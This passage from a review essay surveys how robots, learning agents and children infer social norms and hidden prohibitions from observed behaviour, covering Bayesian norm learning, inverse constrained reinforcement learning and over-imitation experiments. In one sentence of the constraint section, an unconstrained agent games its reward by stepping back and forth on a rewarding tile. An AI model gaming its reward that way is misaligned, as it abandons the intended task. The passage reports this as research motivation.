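| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants used both characters' behaviour. Their belief in a tray norm fell when Bailey left the tray and rose again when Casey objected. In the litter story, the fully connected model did best. The desire mediation model explained the littering mainly by a wish to drop the paper, so its estimated probability of a norm stayed too high.

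In the tray story, participants thought a norm would change what Bailey wanted and would also make returning the tray more likely whatever Bailey wanted. These estimates contradicted both rivals of the fully connected model, yet both rivals predicted participants' later judgments better than it did, and even the model without norms tied with it. Tan and Ong suggest that participants differed a lot in how they thought norms work, so averaging their answers blurred the differences between models. Many participants were also certain of the norm before anyone had acted, so their belief had little room to rise. Averaged over the two stories, the fully connected model leads the joint effect model by 0.939 to 0.931, which is too small a difference to show which is better. The results show much more clearly that people don't explain behaviour by norms alone.

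Strangers with unfamiliar customs provide a cleaner test. Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms*, showed people groups of five cartoon figures, four of which moved to the bottom of the screen either in a straight line or by jumping. In the last of three experiments, each with 32 participants, the average probability given to a straight-line norm rose from 0.32 when one of the four figures moved that way to 0.57 for two, 0.75 for three and 0.85 for all four. Participants' estimate of whether the fifth figure *wanted* to move in a straight line rose much less, from 0.55 to 0.74. In the best-fitting model, norms do not affect desires, contrary to Tan and Ong's conclusion.

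Duan and colleagues offer two reasons for the disagreement. Tan and Ong showed one person's act at a time, which makes it hard to separate norm from desire, and they used norms that most people have grown up with and come to want to follow. Both reasons are plausible, and a robot in a new workplace is closer to the situation in the animations. But the two leading models differed only modestly in fit, and the animations gave no way to tell a norm from a common habit, because no figure ever reacted to another's jumping.

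### A newcomer among apple pickers

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built an artificial newcomer that reasons along these lines. They start from the Markov game, a standard model of several agents in one world. At each step every agent chooses an action, the world changes with probabilities that depend on all the actions, and each agent collects its own reward. A norm-augmented Markov game adds norms. Each norm ν is a test that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 if it hasn't. Every agent has a probability P(ν) that nearly everybody follows ν, and breaking it costs the agent C(ν). Agents then try to maximise

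R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(history)

The reward R stands for an agent's own desires, and the sum is the expected penalty for breaking norms. Each agent has its own R, but the agents assume they all share the same norms.

The agents collect apples in a version of Melting Pot, a simulator from Google DeepMind. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as a river fills with dirt. Coloured ground marks each agent's territory. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

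Norms in this world are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition consists of an action and a result, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and lies in somebody else's territory. An obligation consists of a precondition, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Agents normally plan to collect apples while respecting the prohibitions. Once an obligation's precondition holds, they switch to planning for its goal, and they handle multiple obligations in the order they arose.

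The newcomer updates its beliefs about the set of norms N after each step:

P(N | actions) ∝ π(actions | history, N) · P(N)

The term π is the probability that the others would have acted as they did if N were in force. To calculate it, the newcomer uses planning to work out the value Q of each action open to them, and assumes they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q).

A simple case shows how fast this works. An agent stands next to an apple on someone else's ground and can take it, which is worth 1, or walk past, which is worth 0. Without a norm, it walks past with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. If a norm lowers the value of taking the apple by 1, both options are worth 0 and the probability is 0.5. Each apple that an agent leaves alone multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.86. Oldenburg and Tan gave every candidate norm an initial probability of 5%, and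 seeing agents leave ten such apples alone would raise this above 95%.

The newcomer assumes that the other agents already know the norms for certain. Otherwise it would have to infer what each agent believes about the norms before it could learn from what they do. It also updates its belief about each norm separately, because the 68 candidates can form about 300 billion billion sets. An apple is worth the same to every agent, so the newcomer can plan for the others as it would for itself. This makes its task easier than the one in the canteen, where the robot doesn't know who enjoys walking to the rack.

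A newcomer that is still unsure of the norms can decide which to follow by thresholding or sampling. With thresholding, it follows a norm once its probability reaches 0.95. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its current beliefs, follows them for 10 or 15 steps, then draws again, so it follows a norm to which it assigns a probability of 0.3 about 30% of the time. Thresholding gives steadier behaviour and suits norms that have serious consequences when broken, while sampling lets the newcomer try out norms it isn't sure of.

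### What the newcomer learned and what it got wrong

In the main experiment, the newcomer used thresholding and watched three experienced agents, who followed two prohibitions and three obligations. It learned most of these norms within 300 steps, while programs that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error, without a model of the world, have needed millions of steps. The group collected more apples and let fewer fields dry up when the norms were in force.

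The newcomer had trouble learning that the farmer was obliged to pay its cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay it, and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, because it took the farmer's failures as evidence that the norm didn't exist. A robot that watches overworked staff miss a hygiene check could make the same mistake. Oldenburg and Tan conclude that a better learner would distinguish between failing at an obligation and not having one.

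The newcomer also learned many norms that nobody followed. With all five norms in force, it had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. It had therefore accepted roughly thirteen norms, about nine of them false.

Some of these rules were near-duplicates. If cleaners must act when the river is 30% dirty, the learner will also see them cleaning at 40%, so a rule with a 40% threshold gains support too. A learner that considered the rules together would recognize that the first one already explains the cleaning. The duplicates do little harm, since an agent that believes both rules behaves much like one that believes only the right one.

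The newcomer inferred other false norms from things that never happened. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it inferred that moving was forbidden at those times. This mistake could matter, because an agent that follows this false norm will stand still when the river most needs cleaning. In a human parallel from Endress and Ahmed, people rarely sing an aria from *Don Giovanni* or pick their nose at the dinner table, but only nose-picking is against the rules.

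### How norms survive when agents are replaced

Oldenburg and Tan then gave the agents limited lifespans. Two agents filled each of the three roles, and whenever one died, a novice took over its role. Three experienced agents were there at the start to pass on the norms, and all the agents chose which norms to follow by sampling.

The prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived only 50 steps. It applied to everyone, so a novice had five others to learn from. The obligations died out, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. A novice cleaner could learn its duties only from the one other cleaner. Sampling made this harder, because an agent on its way to clean the river would give up if its next draw left out that obligation, and the novice would then see no cleaning. A workplace could lose a duty in the same way if only one person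 does it, and does it only occasionally while training a successor.

Norms also emerged among three agents that started with none. Each agent sampled possible norms and tried them out, and the others mistook these experiments for compliance because they wrongly assumed that it already knew the group's norms. The assumption became true when the agents settled on a shared set. No agent punished violations, though each agent's built-in penalty for breaking a norm partly served the same purpose. The resulting norms were often useless, and one of the ten most frequent forbade moving while facing east. Observation and compliance are enough to keep a group consistent, but they don't ensure that its norms are good.

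### Which room the observer thinks it is in

A norm applies to everyone in a context, so the observer has to know where one context ends and another begins. Suppose waiters clear the tables in a café next to the canteen. If the robot treats the two places as one context, half the diners will appear to ignore the norm of clearing their own trays.

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, examines the confusion between shared norms and personal preferences. It describes each norm by an interval [α, β] instead of a single probability. The lower end is the evidence for the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the evidence against it. An observer with no evidence has the interval [0, 1], which narrows as evidence comes in. A single probability of 0.5 can't show whether the observer has seen nobody or has seen a hundred people split evenly.

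People looked at pictures of a library and a boardroom and said whether various actions were permitted in each. Two simulated agents then received these answers one at a time, as if watching people while walking from the library into the boardroom. The first agent could always identify its room. Near the door, the second became uncertain which room it was in, so it counted the answers it received there towards both.

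Of the people surveyed, 42% thought talking was permitted in the library, and all of them thought it was permitted in the boardroom. For talking in the library, the first agent ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64], which contains 0.42. The second ended with [0.57, 0.78], which is too high, and also narrower because the agent used more data, some of it from the wrong room. The survey had no answers about drinking in the library, so the first agent's interval stayed at [0, 1], while the second agent's shrank to [0.29, 0.89]. These figures come from single runs, but any observer that confuses two contexts can become more confident as it becomes less accurate. Sarathy and colleagues propose that such an agent compare its intervals with other agents' or with what people generally agree on, since a mismatch may be a sign that it has been misjudging where it is.

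### Whose things they are

Some norms depend on facts that no camera records. Whether a robot may throw away a mug, for example, depends on whether the mug belongs to somebody. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, taught such norms to Baxter, a two-armed robot. They point out how much a person conveys by stopping a robot with the words "Don't, that's Casey's!" If the object is a mug, the robot can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it must leave the mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

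Their system keeps a list of rules, a list of what people have allowed or forbidden for particular objects, and a probability that each person owns each object. When somebody forbids an action that no rule covers, the system starts from a blanket ban and adds conditions until the ban no longer covers things that people have allowed. It can also reason from a rule to an owner:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden)

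If the robot knows it mustn't throw away other people's things, and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, the cup probably belongs to somebody.

In simulations, three people owned five blocks each and five blocks had no owner. The robot was not allowed to throw away anything with an owner, pick up anything that belonged to person 2, or collect red blocks. The rule about person 2 looks like a personal preference, since the other two didn't mind the robot picking up their blocks. To learn this, the robot needed examples involving several owners, just as the observer in the canteen needs several diners. When it knew who owned what and was told what was allowed for every block, its rules gave the right answer 99.5% of the time. This fell to 94.5% with half the blocks and 78.7% with a quarter, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumes everything is allowed. With so few examples, the rules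 it chose often differed a good deal from the real ones.

In another test, the robot set out to throw away all 20 blocks, and people corrected it after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, whereas a robot that never learned would have made 15. The robot learned quickly, but from corrections to its own actions. For an observer, the most important step is inferring such norms from how other people treat each other's things, which Tan and colleagues leave to future work.

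### When the true rule is not among the candidates

The newcomer among the apple pickers and the observer in the tray example both chose from a fixed list of rules. If the true rule isn't on the list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the rules that are. The true rule is bound to be missing often because, as Partington and colleagues note, most rules of behaviour apply only to some people. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till.

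Suppose canteen staff must return their trays and always do, while visitors don't have to and never do. The observer from the tray example considers only two possibilities, that the norm applies to everybody or that there is no norm. If 70 of the first 100 diners are staff, the odds are 3⁷⁰/7³⁰, or about a hundred million to one in favour of a norm for everybody. If 60 are staff, the odds are about 150,000 to one against any norm. A difference of ten diners therefore moves the observer from being almost certain of one wrong answer to being almost certain of the other.

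The learner can catch the mistake by checking how well the leading rule predicts behavior, as well as how far ahead of the other rules it is. If everyone were subject to the norm, about 90 of the 100 diners should have returned their trays, give or take three. Only 70 did, which is far too few, so something is missing from the list of candidate rules. The ownership robot does a rough version of this check. It looks for new rules when more than 10% of what people tell it conflicts with its current ones. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

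The robot can combine conditions it already has, such as colour, place and owner. If it can't represent "member of staff", it can't build a rule that depends on that condition, though it may find a substitute such as "people in blue uniforms". Oldenburg and Tan's 68 candidates included the five real norms, so their experiment didn't test what happens when one is missing. Adding candidates would make a missing norm less likely, but would also give the learner more chances to accept a norm that nobody follows.

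Oldenburg and Tan suggest using language models to supply likely norms in plain words, which would remove the need for a fixed vocabulary and allow sensible rules to be considered first. The model would still have to draw the right conclusions from the behavior it observes. In tests by Li and colleagues, language-model agents learned norms only from their own violations, not from other agents' compliance or violations.

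## Inferring prohibitions from what skilled agents avoid

People who respect a prohibition usually do nothing that an onlooker would notice, and Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer even inferred that some things were forbidden just because they never happened. Avoiding an action is stronger evidence of a prohibition when the action would have helped the person. Suppose a canteen worker carrying a heavy tray walks all the way round the room to reach a rack a few steps in front of her. She knows the room and is in a hurry, so her goal doesn't explain the detour, and the short way is probably forbidden.

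Researchers call this kind of learning constraint inference. It assumes that the demonstrator has solved the problem

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ

Here J(π, r) and J(π, c) are the expected total reward and expected total cost of policy π. The cost c is positive for forbidden actions and zero for all others, so with δ = 0 the demonstrator never does anything forbidden. The observer knows r and must infer c from records of the demonstrator's behaviour.

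*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that various combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. A worker who takes a longer route may be obeying a rule, or she may enjoy the walk. Most methods therefore assume that the observer knows the reward, and look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour the reward doesn't. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, defend this assumption by arguing that designers can often write down a task's goal easily but struggle to list everything the machine mustn't do along the way.

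### Counting paths in a small room

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the prohibitions that best explain which paths are missing from the records. They use the maximum entropy model, in which agents usually take good paths but sometimes take worse ones:

P(path | C) = exp(R(path)) / Z(C) if the path obeys C, and 0 otherwise

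R is a path's total reward, C is a set of prohibitions, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all paths that C allows. A new prohibition that removes paths makes Z(C) smaller, so the remaining paths become more probable. The best C therefore removes as much probability as possible without removing any path a demonstrator took.

Suppose workers in a room laid out as a three-by-three grid carry trays from the bottom left square to a rack in the top right square, moving only up or right. The six possible paths each take four steps, so all six are equally probable at first. The table shows how many of them pass through each square.

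| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 | rack |
| Centre | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bottom | start | 3 | 1 |

Suppose five workers follow the left and top walls, and five follow the bottom and right walls. Nobody enters the middle square, perhaps because the cooks carry hot pans across it. If that square is forbidden, only two of the six paths remain, so the probability of each recorded walk rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Together, the ten walks become 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) times as probable.

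A detour is stronger evidence when paths differ in length. If each step reduces the reward by 1, a path two steps longer than another is only e⁻², or about 0.14, times as probable, so workers would seldom take it without a reason.

Scobee and Sastry add one prohibition at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. Searching all combinations would take too long, and they prove that this method removes at least 63% as much probability as the best combination of the same size. The program stops when another prohibition would hardly improve the match between predicted and recorded paths.

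In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the program learned from 100 demonstrations but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so agents would rarely have moved that way even without the ban. An observer can learn a prohibition only if agents would otherwise have done what it forbids. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Their program started with a model of how people crossed the same space when it was empty. It correctly inferred that something blocked the middle, but also marked three free squares as forbidden.

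If one worker cuts across the middle even once, the program rules out that prohibition, whereas the observer that counted trays only became less sure of the norm. The method also can't distinguish prohibitions from physical limits. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates beyond 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. A robot that learned from this car would treat both limits alike, even if its own engine were stronger.

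### From squares to robots

A robot arm can be in far too many positions for a program to test each one as a possible prohibition. Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network ζ(s, a) whose output is close to 1 for permitted actions and close to 0 for forbidden ones. First, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can while avoiding whatever the network currently forbids. The training program then compares the agent's paths with the demonstrator's and changes the network's weights in the direction

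mean of ∇ log ζ over demonstrated paths − mean of ∇ log ζ over the agent's paths

This raises ζ where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where only the agent goes. Where both go equally often, the terms cancel. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. The two steps repeat until the agent behaves like the demonstrator.

One test used a rectangular track with tiles that gave a reward. An agent without constraints learned to step back and forth on one tile, which earned more reward than going round the track. An agent trained with constraints learned from a demonstrator that went round the track also went round. In two other tests, simulated walking robots learned to stay out of a region behind their starting point, although walking backwards was easier for them than walking forwards. An imitation method that was also given the reward did equally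 well in these tests.

Anwar and colleagues used their own method and an imitation method to infer constraints from one walking robot, then transferred them to two other robots, one of which had two disabled legs. With the constraints from their method, the new robots performed as well as an expert. The imitation method apparently forbade too much. With its constraints, the new robots broke no rules but earned less reward than a robot that ignored the rules, even though the test stopped every run at the first violation.

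While the network is still wrong, the agent breaks the real rules, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a laboratory full of acid. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by learning from safe demonstrations alone. Their program learns from the records how actions change the robot's surroundings, then simulates small changes to the demonstrator's path that would have earned more. The demonstrator passed these up, so the program treats them as probably forbidden. It also uses a condition from optimisation theory:

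λ · c(s, a) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and c(s, a) ≤ 0

In this version, c is negative inside the permitted region and zero at its edge, and λ measures how much the demonstrator would gain if the edge moved slightly. Since λ can be positive only where c is zero, a demonstrator that could gain from a small forbidden change must be at the edge. In simulations, the method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from recorded data, and the resulting behaviour was safer.

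### Why one task is not enough

Suppose all ten workers in the room of nine squares follow the bottom and right walls. The program forbids the middle square first, as before. One other path remains, along the left and top walls, and forbidding any square on it raises the probability of each recorded walk from 1/2 to 1. This improves the fit by log 2, about 0.69, which is above Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so the stopping rule doesn't prevent it. The program therefore forbids a harmless route because nobody happened to use it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that a program that can forbid any combination of actions will always forbid everything that isn't in its data.

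*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem by using demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraints. A kitchen robot, for example, shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already posed the problem of learning shared constraints, using the example of a car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. In the room of nine squares, one worker might walk up the left wall to a cupboard in the corner, and another might carry a bucket from the cupboard along the top wall. The records would then contradict a ban on the squares they used, but would still be consistent with the ban on the middle square.

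The method of Kim and colleagues alternates between two steps. For each task i, an agent learns the policy πᵢ that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The program then chooses the constraint c that makes the following sum large, where Eᵢ is the expert's policy in task i:

Σ [ J(πᵢ, c) − J(Eᵢ, c) ]

A constraint scores well if it assigns a high penalty to what the agents do and a low penalty to what the experts do. It loses points if it forbids something an expert does in any of the tasks.

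Identifying the true constraint everywhere takes many tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that it can be done with as many distinct experts as there are pairs of state and action, provided that the constraint reduces each expert's reward. A grid of nine squares with four possible moves in each has 36 such pairs. Far fewer tasks are enough for a robot that only has to behave well on tasks like those it has seen, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But halving the permitted error takes four times as many tasks.

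In their experiments, a simulated walking robot first had to keep below a speed of 0.75 or stay on one side of a line. These constraints were simple enough to learn from a single task. After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was off by 0.006, and the line matched to three decimal places. An adapted version of the 2018 method was off by 0.246 on the speed limit and 0.311 on the line. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's movements, the program no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but the robot earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

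The robot then had to learn the walls of a maze from experts walking to ten different places. It could pass through walls in training, so only the experts' detours showed where the walls were. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs didn't work either, probably because each network marked most of the area outside its own expert's path as forbidden. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

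The method depends on the constraint being the same in every task. If cleaners may move an absent reader's notebook to wipe the table but other staff may not touch it, a program designed to find one shared rule will tend to infer that everyone may move it. There is some evidence that prohibitions apply more widely than other norms. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, asked people to name norms for eight places. Of the 80 most frequently named prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 most frequently named prohibitions.

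The observer must also know the reward for every task. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) drops this requirement by treating only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour as safe. This guarantees safety, but Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to such mixtures may do very badly at a new task.

### Does the observer need a separate constraint?

A large enough penalty in the reward function can also keep a robot out of the middle square. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that ordinary IRL is therefore sufficient. A constrained agent in effect maximises r − λc, where r is the task's reward, c is the penalty for breaking the constraint, and λ is a weight that training adjusts until the agent obeys. An observer that is learning c anyway, and may multiply it by any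 positive number, can include λ in c and maximise r − c. This removes one of three nested optimisation loops. The observer still knows r and learns only what to subtract from it.

In tests on five simulated robots, the full version of Hugessen and colleagues' method earned more reward than a standard constraint method and generally broke the rules less often. Both methods still worked when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. The researchers caution that results varied a lot between training runs and that the two methods also used different basic learning algorithms.

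Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that correcting the reward takes less data. Their upper bound on the data needed is lower by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards, or 100 when γ = 0.9. But they show that the corrected reward may not keep the robot safe in a new setting. Suppose crossing the middle of the canteen saves 2 units of effort, and the observer has learned a penalty of 3 for crossing. If an urgent delivery makes the short cut worth 5, the robot gains 2 by crossing, whereas a robot with a constraint would stay out however much it could save.

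*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also warns that a reward that absorbs the constraints may not transfer to new surroundings or new constraints. Hugessen and colleagues, however, argue that their method loses nothing in transfer, because a designer can take the learned penalty out of the reward and use it as a constraint, with a new λ for each task. In the canteen example, λ would rise until crossing was no longer worthwhile. The failure there comes from keeping the old weight on the penalty, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

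Separate constraints and reward corrections still differ in what the observer may learn. Yue and colleagues let a constraint penalise an unseen action only if it would have earned more reward than what the expert did. A reward correction may penalise any unseen action, including one the expert had no reason to take. When the robot's task changes, such a penalty could keep it from doing something harmless and useful. Separate constraints therefore seem safer for a robot that will move between tasks, but the simpler reward correction may be enough for a robot that stays with one task.

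### Following a norm without representing it

Machine ethics researchers have a related dispute about whether a robot that behaves correctly also needs to represent the norms it follows. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, call IRL an implicit approach because the robot ends up with a reward function and a policy but no norms. They favour an explicit approach, in which the robot keeps a list of what is obligatory and permitted and can cite an item on it when asked why it did something.

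Their learner deliberately starts by assuming that whatever a demonstrator does in a given state is obligatory and everything else is forbidden, which is the conclusion Kim and colleagues try to avoid. If another demonstrator does something different in the same state, the learner treats both actions as permitted, so its rules become less strict as it watches more people.

They tested the learner in a simulated supermarket with norms against stealing, collisions and blocking the exit. From 1,000 walks to the shopping baskets, it derived a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares it might have to cross. When it then began its own training, it reached the baskets almost every time from the start, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program took about 50 hours to learn a reward function for the same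 walk.

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that these "obligations" are mostly just efficient steps towards the baskets. The walks all came from one trained program, so the learner had little chance to see that other steps were permitted. It also relied on every action having its intended effect. If somebody pushed the robot onto a square that none of the walks had reached, it would have nothing to guide its next step.

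Explicit norms are more useful when two of them conflict. A hospital robot should be quiet in a patient's room but should also answer the patient's questions. A robot that has only copied nurses may well answer, but it has no record that it set one norm aside for another, so it can't explain the choice. Malle and colleagues propose weighing norms by how strongly the community demands each one. The robot would then try to reach its goal while violating norms as little as possible, which might mean lying to save a life. It would be penalized for violating a norm but not rewarded for complying, since otherwise it could collect endless reward just for not crashing into objects.

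Norms can also change. If the library decides that readers may reshelve their own books, a librarian can change one entry in an explicit list. A robot with only a policy would have to watch people follow the new rule and train again, and until then its behaviour would still reflect the old records, which favour the trolley. A separately learned constraint lies between the two. Designers can remove or reuse it without changing the rest of the robot, but if it is a neural network, it has no written rule for them to edit.

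A robot can put mistaken rules on its list. Scheutz and Little also tried to learn more general obligations by comparing two complete shopping trips and noting what changed between the places both shoppers visited. The resulting obligations were to take a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Paying is a real norm, but nobody has to buy food just because they entered a shop. Anyone who reads the list can spot that mistake, which would be much harder to find in the weights of a network.

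## How children and animals learn rules by watching others

Young children have the same difficulty as the program that concluded shoppers must buy food. An adult who shows a child how to do something also does things that nobody requires, and the child has to decide which parts to copy. Psychologists study this by adding an odd or useless step to a demonstration and seeing whether the child copies it.

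### A lamp and a forehead

In an experiment that the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published in 1988, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with his forehead. A week later, the infants got to handle the lamp for the first time, and almost 70% of them tried pressing it with their own foreheads. No infants did this in a control group that hadn't seen the adult do it.

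Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) wanted to know why infants would copy an adult who used her forehead when using a hand is easier. One group of 14-month-olds saw the adult use her forehead while her hands were free. Another group saw her do the same while she pretended to be cold and held a blanket round herself with her hands. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that a week later, 69% of the infants in the first group tried their foreheads, against 21% in the second. All the infants also used their hands.

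Gergely and colleagues inferred that the infants had considered why the adult used her head. If her hands were free, she must have had a reason to prefer her head, so the method was worth copying. She had no choice when her hands were under the blanket, but the infants could do better by using their own hands. Psychologists call this selective copying rational imitation.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket had merely distracted the infants. They repeated both conditions and found a similar difference: 10 of 14 infants copied the adult with free hands, and 4 of 14 copied the one in the blanket. For a third group, the adult wore the blanket during five minutes of play beforehand and kicked a ball because she couldn't throw it. These infants had plenty of time to notice that she couldn't use her hands,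 yet 11 of 15 copied her. For the last group, her hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table, and 8 of 15 copied her. The drop from 10 of 14 could easily be chance in groups this small, but the 11 infants who copied the adult after playing with her in the blanket are hard to reconcile with rational imitation.

Another explanation, which Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues proposed in 2011, is that infants more readily copy an adult whose posture matches their own. Infants who lean forward to touch a lamp put their hands on the table to steady themselves. In the experiment, infants copied often when the adult's hands rested on two balls on the table, and less often when she held her empty hands in the air. In another paper that year, Paulus and colleagues argued that infants' imitation also depends on whether the action produces an effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating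 the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that the results in that second paper have other explanations. Beisert and colleagues point out that posture also fails to explain why infants copied the adult they had got used to seeing in a blanket.

Heimann and colleagues then tested 63 infants and found no significant difference in how often they copied an adult who touched a lamp with her forehead, whether her hands were visible or covered by a blanket. In a laboratory, 50% of 30 infants averaging almost 17 months old copied her after about half an hour. At home or in day care, 42% of 33 infants aged about 13 months did so. Only two infants had touched the lamp with their heads without seeing anyone do it. However, the adult in these studies gave no sign of being cold, so the infants had less reason to think that the blanket kept her from using her hands.

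Infants' ability to remember and copy a strange action has therefore held up much better than the claim that they work out the reasons for it. When Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) had the adult neither speak to the infants nor look at them, the infants imitated less, and whether the adult's hands were free or occupied made much less difference. This matters for machines meant to learn from bystanders, because people going about their work, such as canteen staff, rarely address a robot that is watching them.

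### Copying steps that do nothing

Somewhat older children copy actions even when they can see that the actions have no effect. Psychologists call this over-imitation, which means copying actions that neither the task nor any actual norm requires. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* recounts that Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that chimpanzees copy every step about as much as children do when they can't see how the box works, but tend to copy only the useful steps when they can see how it works.

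Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to stop children from copying an adult's unnecessary actions. They first trained three- to five-year-olds to point out "silly" steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for getting it right. The children then watched an adult open puzzle boxes with a mixture of useful and useless steps. They kept copying the useless ones, even after being told to leave out anything unnecessary. They mostly stopped when the useless step involved an object that wasn't connected to the box.

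Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat whatever an adult does on purpose to an object as part of how the object works. On this view, over-imitation comes from a mistaken causal belief. Copying everything would also help children with the many machines they don't understand, since they can drop the unnecessary parts later.

Adults do the same. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes high levels of over-imitation among zoo visitors of all ages who didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. They had no social interaction with the demonstrator, so it seems unlikely that they copied to please anyone.

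### Belief, belonging or a rule

Some researchers think that children copy useless steps mainly because they want to be like the person demonstrating them. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes this affiliative account as based on a deep motivation to belong to a group. If affiliation fully explained the copying, children should copy more closely when they like the person. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind models equally at first, and preferred the kind model's method only after they learned that the task had several solutions. Affiliation may therefore help children choose between methods without explaining why they initially copied the useless step.

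The remaining explanation is that children think the useless step is a norm. Kenward (2012) had 48 children, aged three and five, watch a demonstration with a puppet. When the puppet then skipped the useless step, most of the children protested, some in the language of rules. They protested even after the puppet had reached the goal. A child who merely believed the step was needed to open the box should have been surprised by the puppet's success but would have had no reason to object to it.

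Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that studies commonly use this sequence of demonstration, child's turn and puppet's turn, and that children often criticize the puppet. They infer that children understand the demonstration as showing how everyone should do the activity. Keupp and other colleagues (2016) also found that preschoolers copied useless steps less when copying meant giving something up. This too counts against a purely causal explanation, because a child who thought a step was necessary would do it anyway if the reward was worth it. The finding is consistent with children following a norm, since people weigh norms against other things they want, but it is equally consistent with children wanting to be liked.

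The norm account best explains the protests, but a habit of copying everything more easily explains what the zoo visitors did. Both processes probably occur, and the usual experiments do not separate them well. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* (Marin, Richert and Fong, 2026) points out that almost all of these experiments use a puzzle box with a visible reward inside, so some children may copy because they hope to keep what they find. Experimenters also differ in how they answer questions, and a prompt such as "do it however you want" may change what the child does next.

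Marin and colleagues also object to the scoring. Most studies record only whether a child performed the useless step, so a child who taps the box once scores the same as one who copies the adult's three taps. But real customs can require exact details. The correct depth of a bow in Japan depends on the occasion and the person, and some prayers require a fixed number of repetitions in a fixed order. The existing studies therefore provide little evidence about whether children would learn such a rule exactly.

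### A norm from a single action

Researchers now rely mainly on children's protests against rule-breaking as evidence that they see a norm and not just a useful method. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught a simple game to 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. A puppet then asked to join in and made a wrong move. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a setting where it wasn't a mistake. Both age groups objected or tried to correct the puppet more often when the move broke the rules, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

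The puppet's mistake did the children no harm. *The emergence of human prosociality* explains why this matters. Someone who only follows a norm may just be avoiding sanctions, whereas an unaffected onlooker who enforces it seems to care about how the group does things. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, older children, aged five, invent rules for new games they play together and protest even at violations that would have helped them win.

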